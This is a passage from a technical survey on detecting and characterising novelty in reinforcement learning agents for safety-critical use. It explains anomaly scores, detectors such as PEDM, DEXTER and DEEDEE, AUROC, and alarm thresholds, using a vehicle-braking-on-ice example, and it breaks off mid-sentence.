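# Detecting and characterising novelty in reinforcement learning agents for safety-critical use

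## What counts as novelty for a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent acts, observes what follows and receives a number called a reward. Nobody shows it the correct action, but it learns from these rewards to choose actions that bring more reward in the long run. Researchers have trained such agents to play Go and StarCraft, steer stratospheric balloons and control the plasma in fusion experiments.

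An agent's skill is tied to the conditions it was trained in. If those conditions change later, the agent still produces an action for every input, and the action may not show that the input was unfamiliar. In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) list the lack of safety guarantees in such situations as one of the main reasons reinforcement learning is still hard to use outside the laboratory. Research on novelty aims to let an agent notice that its world has changed, work out what has changed, and respond without causing harm.

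### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, 2026) defines it by five elements: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step t, the agent observes the environment's state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward.

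The rule P is called the transition dynamics. In a driving task, it covers the physics, such as how quickly the car slows when the brake is applied and how far it travels in that time. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Training searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where a γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

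Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, states this model's assumptions: the agent observes the complete state, the next state depends only on the present state and action, and the process is stationary, meaning that P and R never change. A change in the world after training violates stationarity and often full observability too. Haider and colleagues point out that the state can safely omit a property that never varies, because the agent learns its effect through experience. Once the property starts to vary, the agent lacks information it needs.

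The damage novelty causes depends partly on whether the agent is still learning. Most deployed agents are not, because their designers train them until performance is acceptable and then freeze the policy. The same observation then always leads to the same choice, or the same odds of each choice. Balloch recalls how the human player MaNa found a strategy that the StarCraft agent AlphaStar could not counter, and how researchers beat the Go program KataGo in 14 games out of 15. Neither program adapted. An agent that was still learning might have, but training on new data can also wipe out skills the agent still needs, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

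Haider and colleagues ran their experiments in simulation with a frozen policy, as did Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*. Such results measure how well a detector monitors a fixed agent. They are less certain to hold for an agent whose behaviour changes while the detector runs.

### A vehicle on ice

For example, a vehicle might learn to brake on dry road. It observes its speed and position, and it can either cruise or brake fully as it approaches a fixed obstacle. On dry road, full braking slows it at 4 m/s². A vehicle travelling at speed v that slows at a rate a stops in a distance of v²/(2a), so from 20 m/s it needs 400/8 = 50 m. The learned policy starts braking 55 m before the obstacle, which leaves a margin of 5 m.

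Now the road ices over, and full braking slows the vehicle at only 1 m/s². The stopping distance from 20 m/s becomes 200 m. The fixed policy still starts braking 55 m from the obstacle, and the vehicle hits it at about 17 m/s.

While the vehicle cruises, its observations on ice are identical to those on dry road. After one second of full braking from 20 m/s, its speed is 19 m/s on ice, compared with 16 m/s on dry road. But 19 m/s is an ordinary speed. In training the agent braked early, late and sometimes not at all, from many speeds, so it encountered nearly every combination of speed and position. It never encountered a full second of full braking that reduced its speed by only 1 m/s. The novelty is therefore in the transition, and it appears only when the vehicle brakes.

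Most established methods for novelty detection come from image classification, where the classifier receives its images from outside. According to Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) in *OOD-RL-Bench*, reinforcement learning differs mainly because an agent helps produce its own future inputs, since each action alters the next state, and because the dynamics can change while every individual state stays plausible. For example, a speedometer reading of 19 m/s can look normal even after the dynamics have changed, so a detector built to find unusual images would miss the change.

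In the braking example only the dynamics change, but real ice usually affects the observations too. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a self-driving car in a hailstorm, where ice both disturbs the camera images and makes the road slippery. They call a change in the observations alone a sensory anomaly and a change in the dynamics, which is harder to see, a semantic anomaly.

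### Novelty and its look-alikes

A novelty is a lasting change, not present in an agent's training, in what the agent observes or in how its environment responds to its actions. "Lasting" follows Zollicoffer and colleagues, who distinguish a permanent shift from a one-off error. They add that an agent may not encounter the shift immediately, or may need to take several actions before it becomes apparent.

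Balloch counts a change as novel only if it is sudden and impossible to anticipate. This excludes brakes that wear down over a year, though he grants that many real problems build up gradually. Mittag and colleagues include slow environmental shifts in what a detector should catch. SAIL-ON, an American defence research programme, began by defining novel situations as those that violate assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025) calls this a good definition that covers a very broad space. Whether training included winter roads is a separate question from whether they fall within the vehicle's operational design domain, the conditions for which its makers specified it.

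Many papers, explicitly in the case of Haider and colleagues, use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) as a synonym for "novel". Strictly, OOD means statistically unlike the training data, and an OOD reading is not always a sign of novelty. If a speed sensor reports 90 m/s for a tenth of a second, the reading is far out of distribution, but the world has not changed and the next reading is normal. A smudge on a camera lens, by contrast, distorts every image until somebody wipes it off. A detector cannot tell from the first odd reading whether the cause is a brief glitch or something lasting like the smudge, so it has to wait for more readings, which delays detection.

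An event that was rare in training can be mistaken for a novel one. If a deer ran into the road in one training run out of ten thousand, a statistical detector may well rate the next deer as highly unusual because there is little data on such events. The deer is not a novelty, since training included one, but the policy may still handle it badly.

"Novelty" also has an older use in reinforcement learning that has little to do with change. To keep an agent from settling too early on mediocre behaviour, designers often add a novelty bonus during training, which is an extra reward for reaching states the agent has seldom visited. Balloch compares eleven methods of encouraging exploration, several of which reward varied experience in this way. The bonus is high at the start, when everything is unfamiliar although nothing has changed, and it shrinks as the agent becomes familiar with its environment.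 A bonus that counts visits to states would stay low on the icy road, because the agent has already encountered those speeds and positions many times.

Situations can be unknown to an agent for reasons other than a changed world. Haider and colleagues distinguish three causes:

- **A changed environment.** Something differs from training, either because the designers left it out or because an outside influence has altered it. Ice on a road that was always dry in training is of this kind.
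- **Too little exploration.** The training environment contained the situation, but the agent never got there. Perhaps the simulator had an icy bridge at its far end and the vehicle never drove that far.
- **Insufficient learning.** The agent met the situation and failed to retain it, because the network was too small, the training too short, or later lessons overwrote earlier ones.

Only the changed environment is novelty in the sense defined above. The distinction matters in practice because more or better training in the same simulator could expose gaps in exploration and learning before deployment, whereas no amount of training in a simulator without ice will reveal problems caused by ice. On the road, however, the agent may be unable to tell the three cases apart, and an alarm alone is not enough to identify which one triggered it.

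An alarm also does not necessarily mean danger. Haider and colleagues stress that an unknown situation need not lead to a harmful decision. Balloch uses the term "nuisance novelties" for changes that do not alter the best way to do the task. Some of his test worlds even become easier, for example when lava that used to end the game becomes safe to walk on.

### Why there is no single measure of similarity

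The strictest rule would treat a situation as unknown unless the agent met exactly the same one in training. This has some appeal for safety, because the agent's behaviour in every permitted situation is already on record. But a vehicle whose speed varies continuously almost never repeats a state exactly, so the rule would raise an alarm at nearly every moment. A usable rule has to accept situations that are similar to those in training. Haider and colleagues list seven bases for judging similarity, which do not all give the same answer for the vehicle on ice.

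| Basis of comparison | How one might measure it | The vehicle on ice |
|---|---|---|
| Single states | Distance between two state vectors | Familiar: these speeds and positions all occurred in training |
| Trajectories | Summed distance between two sequences of states and actions | Familiar while cruising, less so with every second of braking |
| The whole process | Density of the data under a model of training, or error in predicting the next state | Novel from the first second of braking |
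| Context | Change in a parameter of the environment, such as friction | Novel at once, provided that something measures grip |
| Meaning | No general method | Depends on whether "icy road" is a category of its own |
| Value | Difference in expected future reward | Novel at 20 m/s, where a crash is coming; familiar at 3 m/s, where the 5 m margin still suffices |
| Task | Whether the job is the same | Familiar: stop before the obstacle |

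Each basis has a weakness. Distance between trajectories ignores their shape, so a path that runs close to the training data but does something quite different can count as more similar than a path with the right shape a little farther away. Comparing whole processes handles this better, but an MDP is usually too complicated to describe with a simple formula. Researchers therefore train a dynamics model to predict the next state and treat its errors as a sign that the process has changed. For the vehicle, the model predicts 16 m/s and the speedometer reads 19 m/s, an error of 3 m/s. Value would come closest to what a safety engineer cares about, but the reward signal is usually unavailable once the agent is in operation. A change of task can also make everything look new when the world hasn't changed. For example, a robot arm told to throw boxes passes through quite different states from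 one told to pick them up.

The choice matters because a detector can find only the kinds of change its similarity measure registers. Even a well-built detector that compares single states would miss the ice.

People are not reliable judges of what a trained policy can cope with, which makes it hard to define novelty by that test. Fraunhofer's *Out-of-distribution detection for reinforcement learning* (2022) describes an agent that has learned to stack cubes and then receives either a bigger cube or a sphere. Both look new, but the article treats only the sphere as beyond the agent's abilities. In robot-arm tests that Haider and colleagues later ran on a different task, however, the policy failed more often with an enlarged box than with a sphere.

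### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector computes an anomaly score at each time step, a number that should rise when conditions are novel, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Suppose that a detector scores nine stops, four on ice and five on dry road:

- **Ice:** 9, 8, 6, 3
- **Dry road:** 7, 5, 4, 2, 1

At a threshold of 5.5, three of the four icy stops raise an alarm, so the true positive rate (the share of novel cases that raise an alarm) is 75%. One of the five dry stops also raises an alarm, so the false positive rate (the share of ordinary cases that raise an alarm) is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 detects all four icy stops but causes false alarms on three of the five dry stops. Raising it to 7.5 removes the false alarms but misses two of the four icy stops.

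Since each threshold gives a different pair of rates, researchers often report a single figure that covers all thresholds, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen novel case scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Here, the four icy stops and five dry stops form 20 icy-dry pairs. The icy stops with scores of 9 and 8 are each higher than all five dry stops, the one with 6 is higher than four, and the one with 3 is higher than two. The icy stop scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector gives 1.

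A novelty detector with an AUROC of 0.8 can still be impractical in a vehicle, because it has to run at one threshold and novelty is usually rare. If one stop in a thousand is on ice, a false positive rate of 20% means about 200 false alarms in those thousand stops, against at most one real detection, and drivers would soon switch the detector off.

The AUROC also depends on which cases the evaluators call novel. Haider and colleagues, following common practice, first labelled every time step in an altered environment as novel, whether or not the alteration had yet had any effect. Suppose the vehicle spends half its time on ice cruising and the other half braking. No detector that relies on speed and position could tell the cruising steps from ordinary ones, so it would score them above ordinary steps only half the time. Even if it scored every braking step on ice above every ordinary step,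 its AUROC would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. A low score can therefore result from missing evidence as well as from a poor detector.

### From detection to response

Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, write that after a change an agent must detect the novelty, characterise it and then accommodate it, with little time and little experience of the new conditions. A vehicle on an icy road, for example, detects the novelty when it finds that braking no longer works as it did in training. It characterises the novelty by working out that the road has lost grip, roughly when this happened, and how much grip was lost. It might accommodate the change by slowing down, handing control to a simpler and more cautious controller, stopping to wait for a person, or learning a new policy for ice.

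Researchers disagree about whether the early steps are always necessary. Zollicoffer and colleagues hold that an agent must detect a novelty before it can either halt or adapt. Balloch, who co-wrote that paper, writes in his thesis that adaptation needs neither explicit detection nor characterisation. The two positions fit different agents. An agent that never stops learning can gradually learn to brake earlier without detecting that the road has changed. A frozen policy cannot adapt this way, so something outside it has to flag the change unless the policy already copes with it.

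The order also matters more in some environments than in others. Haider and colleagues define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk of harm, and risk as the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. An environment is safety-critical when a wrong action in it can do serious harm to people, property or the surroundings, so even a small probability of error matters. In a racing game, the same loss of grip loses the agent a few points, and it can crash a hundred times while it works out what is wrong. On a road, it cannot rely on crashing to find out. Zollicoffer and colleagues similarly object to detectors that wait for the reward to fall, because by then it may be too late to recover. After just one second of braking, the vehicle on ice is 35.5 m from the obstacle, still moving at 19 m/s, and needs another 180.5 m to stop.

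## What signals show an agent that its world has changed?

Designers of an anomaly score do not know in advance what will change, so they fit the score only to ordinary data, usually recorded while the policy runs in its training environment. Some scores take only the current state s_t as input. Others add the action a_t and the next state s_{t+1}, or use a sequence of several steps.

### Distance from the training states

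A simple score measures how far a new state lies from the states in the training data. Ordinary straight-line distance ignores the fact that some quantities vary more than others and that some vary together. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for both:

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the new state, μ is the average training state, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each quantity varies and how closely each pair moves together. For example, suppose a car's left and right wheel speeds have a correlation of 0.9. If both are one standard deviation above average, D² is about 1.05. If one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, D² is 20, although the straight-line distance from the average is the same in both cases.

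In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Zhang, Sun and colleagues applied this distance to the policy network's internal features, taken from its second-to-last layer, instead of the raw state. They estimated a separate mean and covariance for each action the policy might choose, and scored each state by its distance to the nearest of these groups. If the features follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which supplies a threshold. With two features, only 1% of ordinary states should have a D² above 9.21. A second version estimates μ and Σ from the most compact subset of the data, so that a few corrupted images do not distort them.

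Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on Atari games. The unusual states were images with random noise, images altered to mislead the policy, and frames from other games. None of these tests changed how the game responded to an action, so they show only that the method can detect unusual images.

A single mean and covariance also describe the data badly when they form several clusters. If a vehicle always travels at either 2 or 30 m/s, the average is 16 m/s, and the Mahalanobis distance rates that speed as perfectly normal although it never occurred. A nearest-neighbour score avoids this by measuring the average distance to the k closest training examples:

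z(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖x − x₍ᵢ₎‖, summed over the k nearest examples x₍ᵢ₎

The examples can also be whole transitions (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}). Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Under severe disturbances to Cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, comparing transitions instead of single states raised the AUROC from 0.49 to 0.65. The policy corrected the disturbances well enough to stay among familiar states, so the state-only version had almost nothing to detect.

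### Estimated density

A density score measures how thickly the training data lie around a new state. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each of the n training states and adds up the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1/(n hᵈ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h)

K is the shape of a bump, h is its width and d is the number of quantities in the state. The anomaly score is −log p̂(x), which is high where training states are sparse. The method makes no assumption about how the data are distributed, but it needs a lot of data when d is large. For example, a simulated lunar lander, a common test task, has eight quantities in its state. Dividing the range of each into ten gives 100 million cells, nearly all of which will be empty.

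Neural networks such as normalizing flows can estimate densities for images and other large inputs, but their estimates can be misleading. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, studied why these models often assign higher density to simple images from outside the training data than to the training images, yet never generate the outside images. They explain that the probability of landing in a region equals its density times its volume. If the density is 1,000 across a region with a volume of one millionth, the probability is only 0.001. A detector that uses density alone can therefore classify a new input in such a region as normal. Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, addresses this problem by perturbing inputs more strongly the less they resemble stored training examples.

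Density-based detectors also flag states that are rare but not new. At the start of an episode in Cartpole or Pusher, a simulated robot arm task, the agent makes a short movement into a stable position and then stays there. Haider and colleagues found that the detectors rated this normal opening movement as more unusual than later steps with a slight disturbance. Several AUROCs fell to around 0.25, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

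### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. An encoder f compresses the input into a few numbers, and a decoder g tries to rebuild the input from them. Designers train the pair on ordinary data and use the rebuilding error as the score:

z(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The networks are meant to rebuild familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. This approach suits images, where distances computed from raw pixels mean little.

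However, training doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder's reconstruction error will be large on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose that a car's two front wheels always turn at the same speed in training, between 0 and 30 m/s. An autoencoder can compress the two speeds to their average and rebuild both from it. If both sensors then report 90 m/s, a linear autoencoder rebuilds 90 and 90, and the error is zero. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) documents such failures on tabular data and on real images from common benchmarks. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) describes how an autoencoder can fail this way by interpolating between groups of ordinary data or by extrapolating beyond them, as in the wheel example.

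Even a reliable autoencoder misses a change in the dynamics if its only input is the current state. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) therefore used a conditional autoencoder, which receives the previous state as context when it reconstructs the next one. A familiar next state should then produce a large reconstruction error if it did not follow that previous state in training. They designed the score to respond to both poorly explored states and a changed environment.

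A newer variant replaces the autoencoder with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) adds noise to a state or an action and measures how closely the network restores the original. It uses this measure to regulate offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset, rather than to raise alarms during operation.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

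Where a dynamics model has little training data, its predictions depend heavily on accidents of training, such as the network's random starting weights. Designers can exploit this by training an ensemble: several models with different starting weights and different random samples of the data. Their predictions should match where data were plentiful and scatter where data were scarce. The score is the average squared distance of the M predictions ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾ from their mean s̄:

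z_t = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝ⁽ᵐ⁾_{t+1} − s̄_{t+1}‖²

The aim is to measure epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that more data of the same kind cannot remove. Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the two with cars on a highway. If nobody records the cars' speeds, the distances they cover in a given time look random however many cars one observes, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. If the data include speeds but every car so far has travelled at the same speed, the uncertainty about other speeds is epistemic.

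Sedlmeier and colleagues were among the first to try to detect novelty in this way. Their ensembles predicted the expected future reward of each action, and they used the variance of those predictions as the novelty score. In two simple environments, the score separated familiar worlds from altered ones, and the separation was clearer when the alteration was larger. A method that needs less computation, which randomly switches off parts of a single network to imitate an ensemble, did not separate them.

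Later work has exposed a basic weakness, which is that the models can still agree after the world has changed. Suppose three models trained on dry road predict speeds of 15.9, 16.0 and 16.1 m/s after one second of full braking from 20 m/s. Their variance is below 0.01 because training contained plenty of braking from that speed. On ice the true speed is 19 m/s, so all three models are wrong by about 3 m/s. The variance stays the same because its formula does not include the observed next state, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) also note in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. Adding a hundred more models trained on the same dry road would not help.

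A model that receives several past observations could do better, since weak braking in one step would be part of its input at the next. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) tests this with world models, which are dynamics models that predict in a learned, compressed representation, in this case of camera images. In the simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, and three models predict the next step from the last three frames. Partway through a run, the researchers made the floor slippery so that the block slid on after a push.

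The error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its usual value, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its usual value. An alarm based on disagreement flagged 2% of the slippery runs, below the 5% false alarm rate the researchers had set. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

Khan and Šiljak traced the cause by altering the models' inputs. The models used the block's position but not its response to earlier pushes, although the frames contained that information. The original published model had the same flaw despite being trained on far more data than their own three, which suggests that limited data was not the cause. Because none of the models used the evidence that the floor was slippery, it could not make their predictions disagree. Khan and Šiljak conclude that fixing this requires a different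 model design and that a more varied ensemble would not be enough.

Disagreement can also understate ordinary errors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined a published model of a four-legged robot whose five ensemble members share most of one network. Disagreement ranked predictions well from most to least accurate, but it was far too small. If it had matched the errors, about 68% of true values would have fallen within one standard deviation of the prediction. At 100 steps ahead, only 4.6% did. One reason is that disagreement cannot reflect anything the shared network leaves out. Another is that the published code feeds every member the ensemble's average prediction at each step, so their differences never build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the share within one standard deviation rose to 33%.

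*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) also raises a theoretical doubt, arguing that disagreement reflects the training procedure more than any real lack of knowledge. On this account, disagreement collapses where training tightly fixes the prediction. Elsewhere, it is randomness left over from the starting weights, and the designer's choices set its scale. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that even disagreement's ability to rank predictions by their error varies with the agent's states and actions. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 for states and actions like those of the trained policy, but 0.027 under random behaviour, which is too close to zero to draw a conclusion.

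Disagreement works best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, such as a vehicle moving at 60 m/s when training stopped at 30 m/s, though even then it can be unreliable. It works poorly when familiar inputs have unfamiliar consequences.

### Prediction error and PEDM

Unlike disagreement, the prediction error of a dynamics model takes the observed next state into account. Haider and colleagues (2023) built their probabilistic ensemble dynamics model, or PEDM, on this error. It works as follows:

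1. **Record ordinary transitions.** The trained policy runs in its normal environment, and a program stores each state, action and next state. Haider and colleagues recorded 50 episodes and set aside a tenth of them for choosing a threshold.
2. **Train five networks.** Each network starts from different weights and learns from its own random sample of the transitions, drawn with replacement.
3. **Predict a range of outcomes.** For each quantity in the next state, a network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ². Training minimises ½ log σ² + (s_{t+1} − μ)²/(2σ²). The second term penalises errors, but less so when the network predicts a large variance. The first term penalises large variances, so predicting a wide range everywhere does not pay.
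4. **Draw samples.** In operation, each network receives the current state and action. The detector draws 200 possible next states from each network's prediction, or 1,000 in total.
5. **Compare them with reality.** Once the agent has acted, the detector computes the mean squared difference between each sample and the next state that actually occurred.
6. **Keep the smallest difference.** This is the anomaly score.

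In symbols, with d quantities in the state, b numbering the networks and k the samples:

z_t = min over b, k of (1/d) ‖ŝ⁽ᵇ'ᵏ⁾_{t+1} − s_{t+1}‖²

Taking the smallest difference helps because many environments are partly random. If a ball can bounce left or right, about half of a good model's samples will be far from the actual outcome. The average difference would then be large even on an ordinary bounce, whereas the smallest stays near zero because some samples went the right way. Haider and colleagues compared the minimum with the maximum, median and mean, and the minimum detected novelty best in all their scenarios. In theory, the minimum could miss real novelty, because with enough samples one will eventually land near any outcome, however strange, but they did not run into this problem with 200 samples per network.

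A detector can also compute the probability density of the observed state directly from μ and σ², without sampling. Haider and colleagues found that this worked about as well on Cartpole, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.96 for sampling. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 23 quantities in its state, it reached only 0.84 against 0.93. They attribute the gap to the fact that, in many dimensions, tiny errors can make the density of an ordinary state extremely low.

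The same experiment allows a direct comparison with disagreement, because both scores can come from the same five networks. Using the variance of the 1,000 samples as the score gave an AUROC of 0.49 on Cartpole and 0.48 on Reacher, another robot-arm task, which is no better than chance. Using the smallest prediction error gave 0.96 and 0.89. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often made similar, overconfident mistakes on the disturbed transitions. Three years later, Khan and Šiljak observed the same pattern on a slippery floor, where prediction error doubled while disagreement fell.

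PEDM can still miss a situation that is unfamiliar but behaves predictably, because it checks whether each action has its usual effect. For example, a delivery robot that enters an unknown building with the same kind of floor may produce no unusual prediction errors. PEDM can also raise false alarms, since a large error may only mean that an ordinary transition was hard to predict. Haider and colleagues found that it performed close to chance when they changed the physics or the actions by only 1%. They regard this as tolerable because the policy earned nearly the same reward as before.

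Agents that work from images can also use prediction error as a signal. For instance, Zollicoffer and colleagues compare a world model's internal predictions with and without the newest image.

### Statistics of a whole stretch of trajectory

Some changes leave every step looking normal, so a score computed from one step at a time cannot detect them. Suppose a speedometer normally reads 0.2 m/s too high or too low at random. One reading that is 0.2 m/s too high is unremarkable, but ten in a row would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

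Nasvytis and colleagues argue that many real faults, such as a smudge on a camera lens, follow this pattern: the error at one moment is closely related to the error at the next. Earlier benchmarks mostly added fresh random noise at each step or made a constant change, such as different gravity. To create more realistic faults, Nasvytis and colleagues generated noise Y_t that partly repeats its own past:

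Y_t = φ Y_{t−1} + ε_t

Here ε_t is fresh random noise and φ sets how much of the previous value carries over. A φ of 0 gives independent noise, while 0.95 gives long runs above or below zero. In a second version, the noise depends on its value two steps earlier.

They added this noise in three settings: to a signal with no task, to the agent's observations, and to the state itself before each transition, which changes the dynamics. Each policy learned its task with independent noise present. At a random moment in each test, the noise became correlated but stayed the same size, so it could only be detected from its pattern over time.

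Their detector, DEXTER, looks for such patterns in the last ten states. It uses a software library to compute 794 statistics for each quantity in the state separately, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between neighbouring values. An isolation forest then scores how unusual these statistics are. The forest consists of many random trees, each of which repeatedly splits the training data at a random value of a random statistic until every example stands alone. Unusual examples tend to separate after only a few splits, so a short path through the trees means a high score. DEXTER averages the scores over all quantities. A variant, DEXTER+C, also accumulates the scores over time.

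On the bare signal, DEXTER reached an AUROC of 0.89 for one-step correlation and 0.83 for two-step correlation, while PEDM was at chance with 0.51 and 0.50. When the noise affected observations, PEDM averaged 0.59. It did well in one case, scoring between 0.81 and 0.87 for one-step correlation on Reacher.

The ranking reversed for sudden, severe changes. When Nasvytis and colleagues added strong noise to the actions in Cartpole, PEDM scored 0.98 and DEXTER only 0.55. DEXTER's ten-step window takes time to fill with unusual data. They suggest using the two detectors together. DEXTER also ignores the actions and never compares one quantity with another, so it cannot check whether the speed still responds properly to the brakes.

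### DEEDEE: two statistics instead of 794

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, asked how many of DEXTER's statistics are necessary. Their detector keeps the ten-step window and the isolation forests but computes only two numbers for each quantity in the state. One is the mean. The paper's abstract calls it an "episode-wise mean", but the method section computes it over the window. The other is a kernel similarity, which measures how close the latest value x₁₀ is to the nine before it:

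k = s · exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σ (x₁₀ − xᵢ)² for i = 1 to 9

The constants s and σ set the scale and the sensitivity. The mean responds to a lasting shift in level, such as a sensor that reads too high, and the similarity responds to a change in short-term movement, such as a new vibration. Neither works reliably alone. In one test, the similarity scored 0.50, the mean 0.70, and the two together 0.77.

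Aljaafari and colleagues report that their detector, DEEDEE, improves on strong earlier detectors by about 5 percentage points on average and uses about 600 times less computation. The gain matches their results for correlated noise in the observations, where the average AUROC is 0.86 for DEEDEE and 0.81 for DEXTER. Where the noise changed the dynamics, the averages are 0.79 and 0.70. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds on a graphics card, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER.

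These savings matter for a small robot with little computing power, but the gain in accuracy does not extend to every kind of change. On four of the five severe disturbances to Reacher, PEDM scored between 0.95 and 0.99, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. All these tests took place in simulation, and DEEDEE's sensitivity setting needs tuning on extra data.

### The braking example in numbers

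The vehicle on ice shows how much a score depends on its inputs. Suppose training speeds averaged 15 m/s with a standard deviation of 6 m/s, and the vehicle brakes fully from 20 m/s.

| Score | Dry road | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the speed from the training average, after one second | 0.2 standard deviations | 0.7 standard deviations |
| Disagreement among three dynamics models (standard deviation) | 0.08 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
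| Error in predicted deceleration | typically 0.2 m/s² | 3 m/s² |

The first score rises by 0.7 standard deviations, which is well within the normal range. Adding the position would not help, since its combinations with speed are familiar too. Disagreement does not change. But the prediction error is clearly abnormal, because the 3 m/s² shortfall in deceleration is 15 times the usual error of 0.2 m/s².

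PEDM would also detect the shortfall, provided that its networks predict a narrow enough range. With a mean of 16 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, the highest of 1,000 samples would be about 16.6 m/s, more than 2 m/s below the true speed of 19 m/s. If the networks had learned a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s, perhaps because the brakes varied a lot in training, some samples would be very close to the true speed and the score would stay near zero.

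DEEDEE might miss the ice, even though it uses a whole stretch of trajectory. With ten speed readings a second, a full window of braking on ice gives d = 2.85. On dry road, d is 1.44 one reading after braking begins and 5.28 after two, so a value near 2.85 is normal at the start of any stop. The mean speed is normal too. On ice, d stays unusually low for as long as the vehicle brakes, but DEEDEE does not check for this within a single window.

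Since cruising looks the same on ice as on dry road, no score based on the dynamics can detect the ice before the vehicle first brakes. Gentle braking might not reveal it either. If the vehicle could brake at 0.5 m/s², it would slow exactly as expected, because the icy road still allows up to 1 m/s². The change shows only when an action needs more grip than the road can provide.

What an agent can detect therefore depends on what it does. An agent that always brakes late and hard will detect the ice only when it already needs to stop. Braking fully but briefly on a clear stretch of road would reveal the ice earlier, because after half a second the vehicle would be travelling at 19.5 m/s instead of the expected 18. If the ice is visible to a camera, a score based on reconstruction or density could respond even before any braking. But it would show only that the road looks different, and a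 harmless change in the light could trigger it too.

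## When should a signal raise an alarm, and can detection be guaranteed?

Designers must choose a threshold at which an anomaly score raises an alarm. Ideally, they would collect scores from ordinary and novel conditions and place the threshold between the two groups. But they rarely have examples of the novelty their agent will meet, and examples of other novelties can mislead them. In the braking example, ice causes an error of 3 m/s² in the predicted deceleration. A threshold of 2 m/s² would detect ice but miss a wet road that causes an error of 1 m/s². Zollicoffer and colleagues argue that tuning a threshold requires some idea of how large the change will be, which nobody has for an unforeseen novelty. Most designers therefore set the threshold using ordinary scores alone.

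### Choosing a threshold from ordinary scores

Suppose a vehicle records 1,000 errors while braking on dry road. Their standard deviation is 0.15 m/s², 990 of them are below 0.6, and the largest, from a pothole, is 1.4. One common rule sets the threshold at a high percentile, such as the 99th. Here that is 0.6, which catches both the wet road and the ice but raises a false alarm on about 1% of ordinary steps. Another rule uses the maximum, 1.4. This would have caused no false alarms on the recorded data, but a single pothole has made the wet road undetectable, and recording more data can raise the threshold but never lower it. A third rule adds a margin above the maximum. *RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) does this for a humanoid robot. In the braking example, a margin of five standard deviations gives a threshold of 2.15, which only the ice exceeds.

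The choice of threshold can matter more than the quality of the score. In their benchmark on a simulated lunar lander, Mittag and colleagues set most thresholds at a high percentile but used the maximum for PEDM, the detector based on a dynamics model's smallest prediction error. PEDM had the best average AUROC of the eight detectors, 0.874, but was the slowest to raise an alarm. It took 271.9 steps on average, in episodes with 334 steps left after the change. That average includes complete misses, which were counted as 334 steps. Mittag and colleagues attribute the delay to the maximum rule, because the scores rose after a change but often stayed below the threshold until late in the episode. A detector based on time-series statistics, with an AUROC of 0.839, needed 49.2 steps.

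### Why a rate per step misleads

A 99th-percentile threshold gives a false alarm on 1% of steps. If a robot makes 50 decisions a second and computes a score for each, that is one false alarm every two seconds on average. A one-minute episode has 3,000 steps, so if the steps are independent, practically every episode will contain a false alarm.

Munn and colleagues, whose monitor runs at this speed, compare detectors at a much stricter limit: a false alarm in at most 0.5% of ordinary episodes. For one-minute episodes with independent steps, the false alarm rate per step, p, must satisfy

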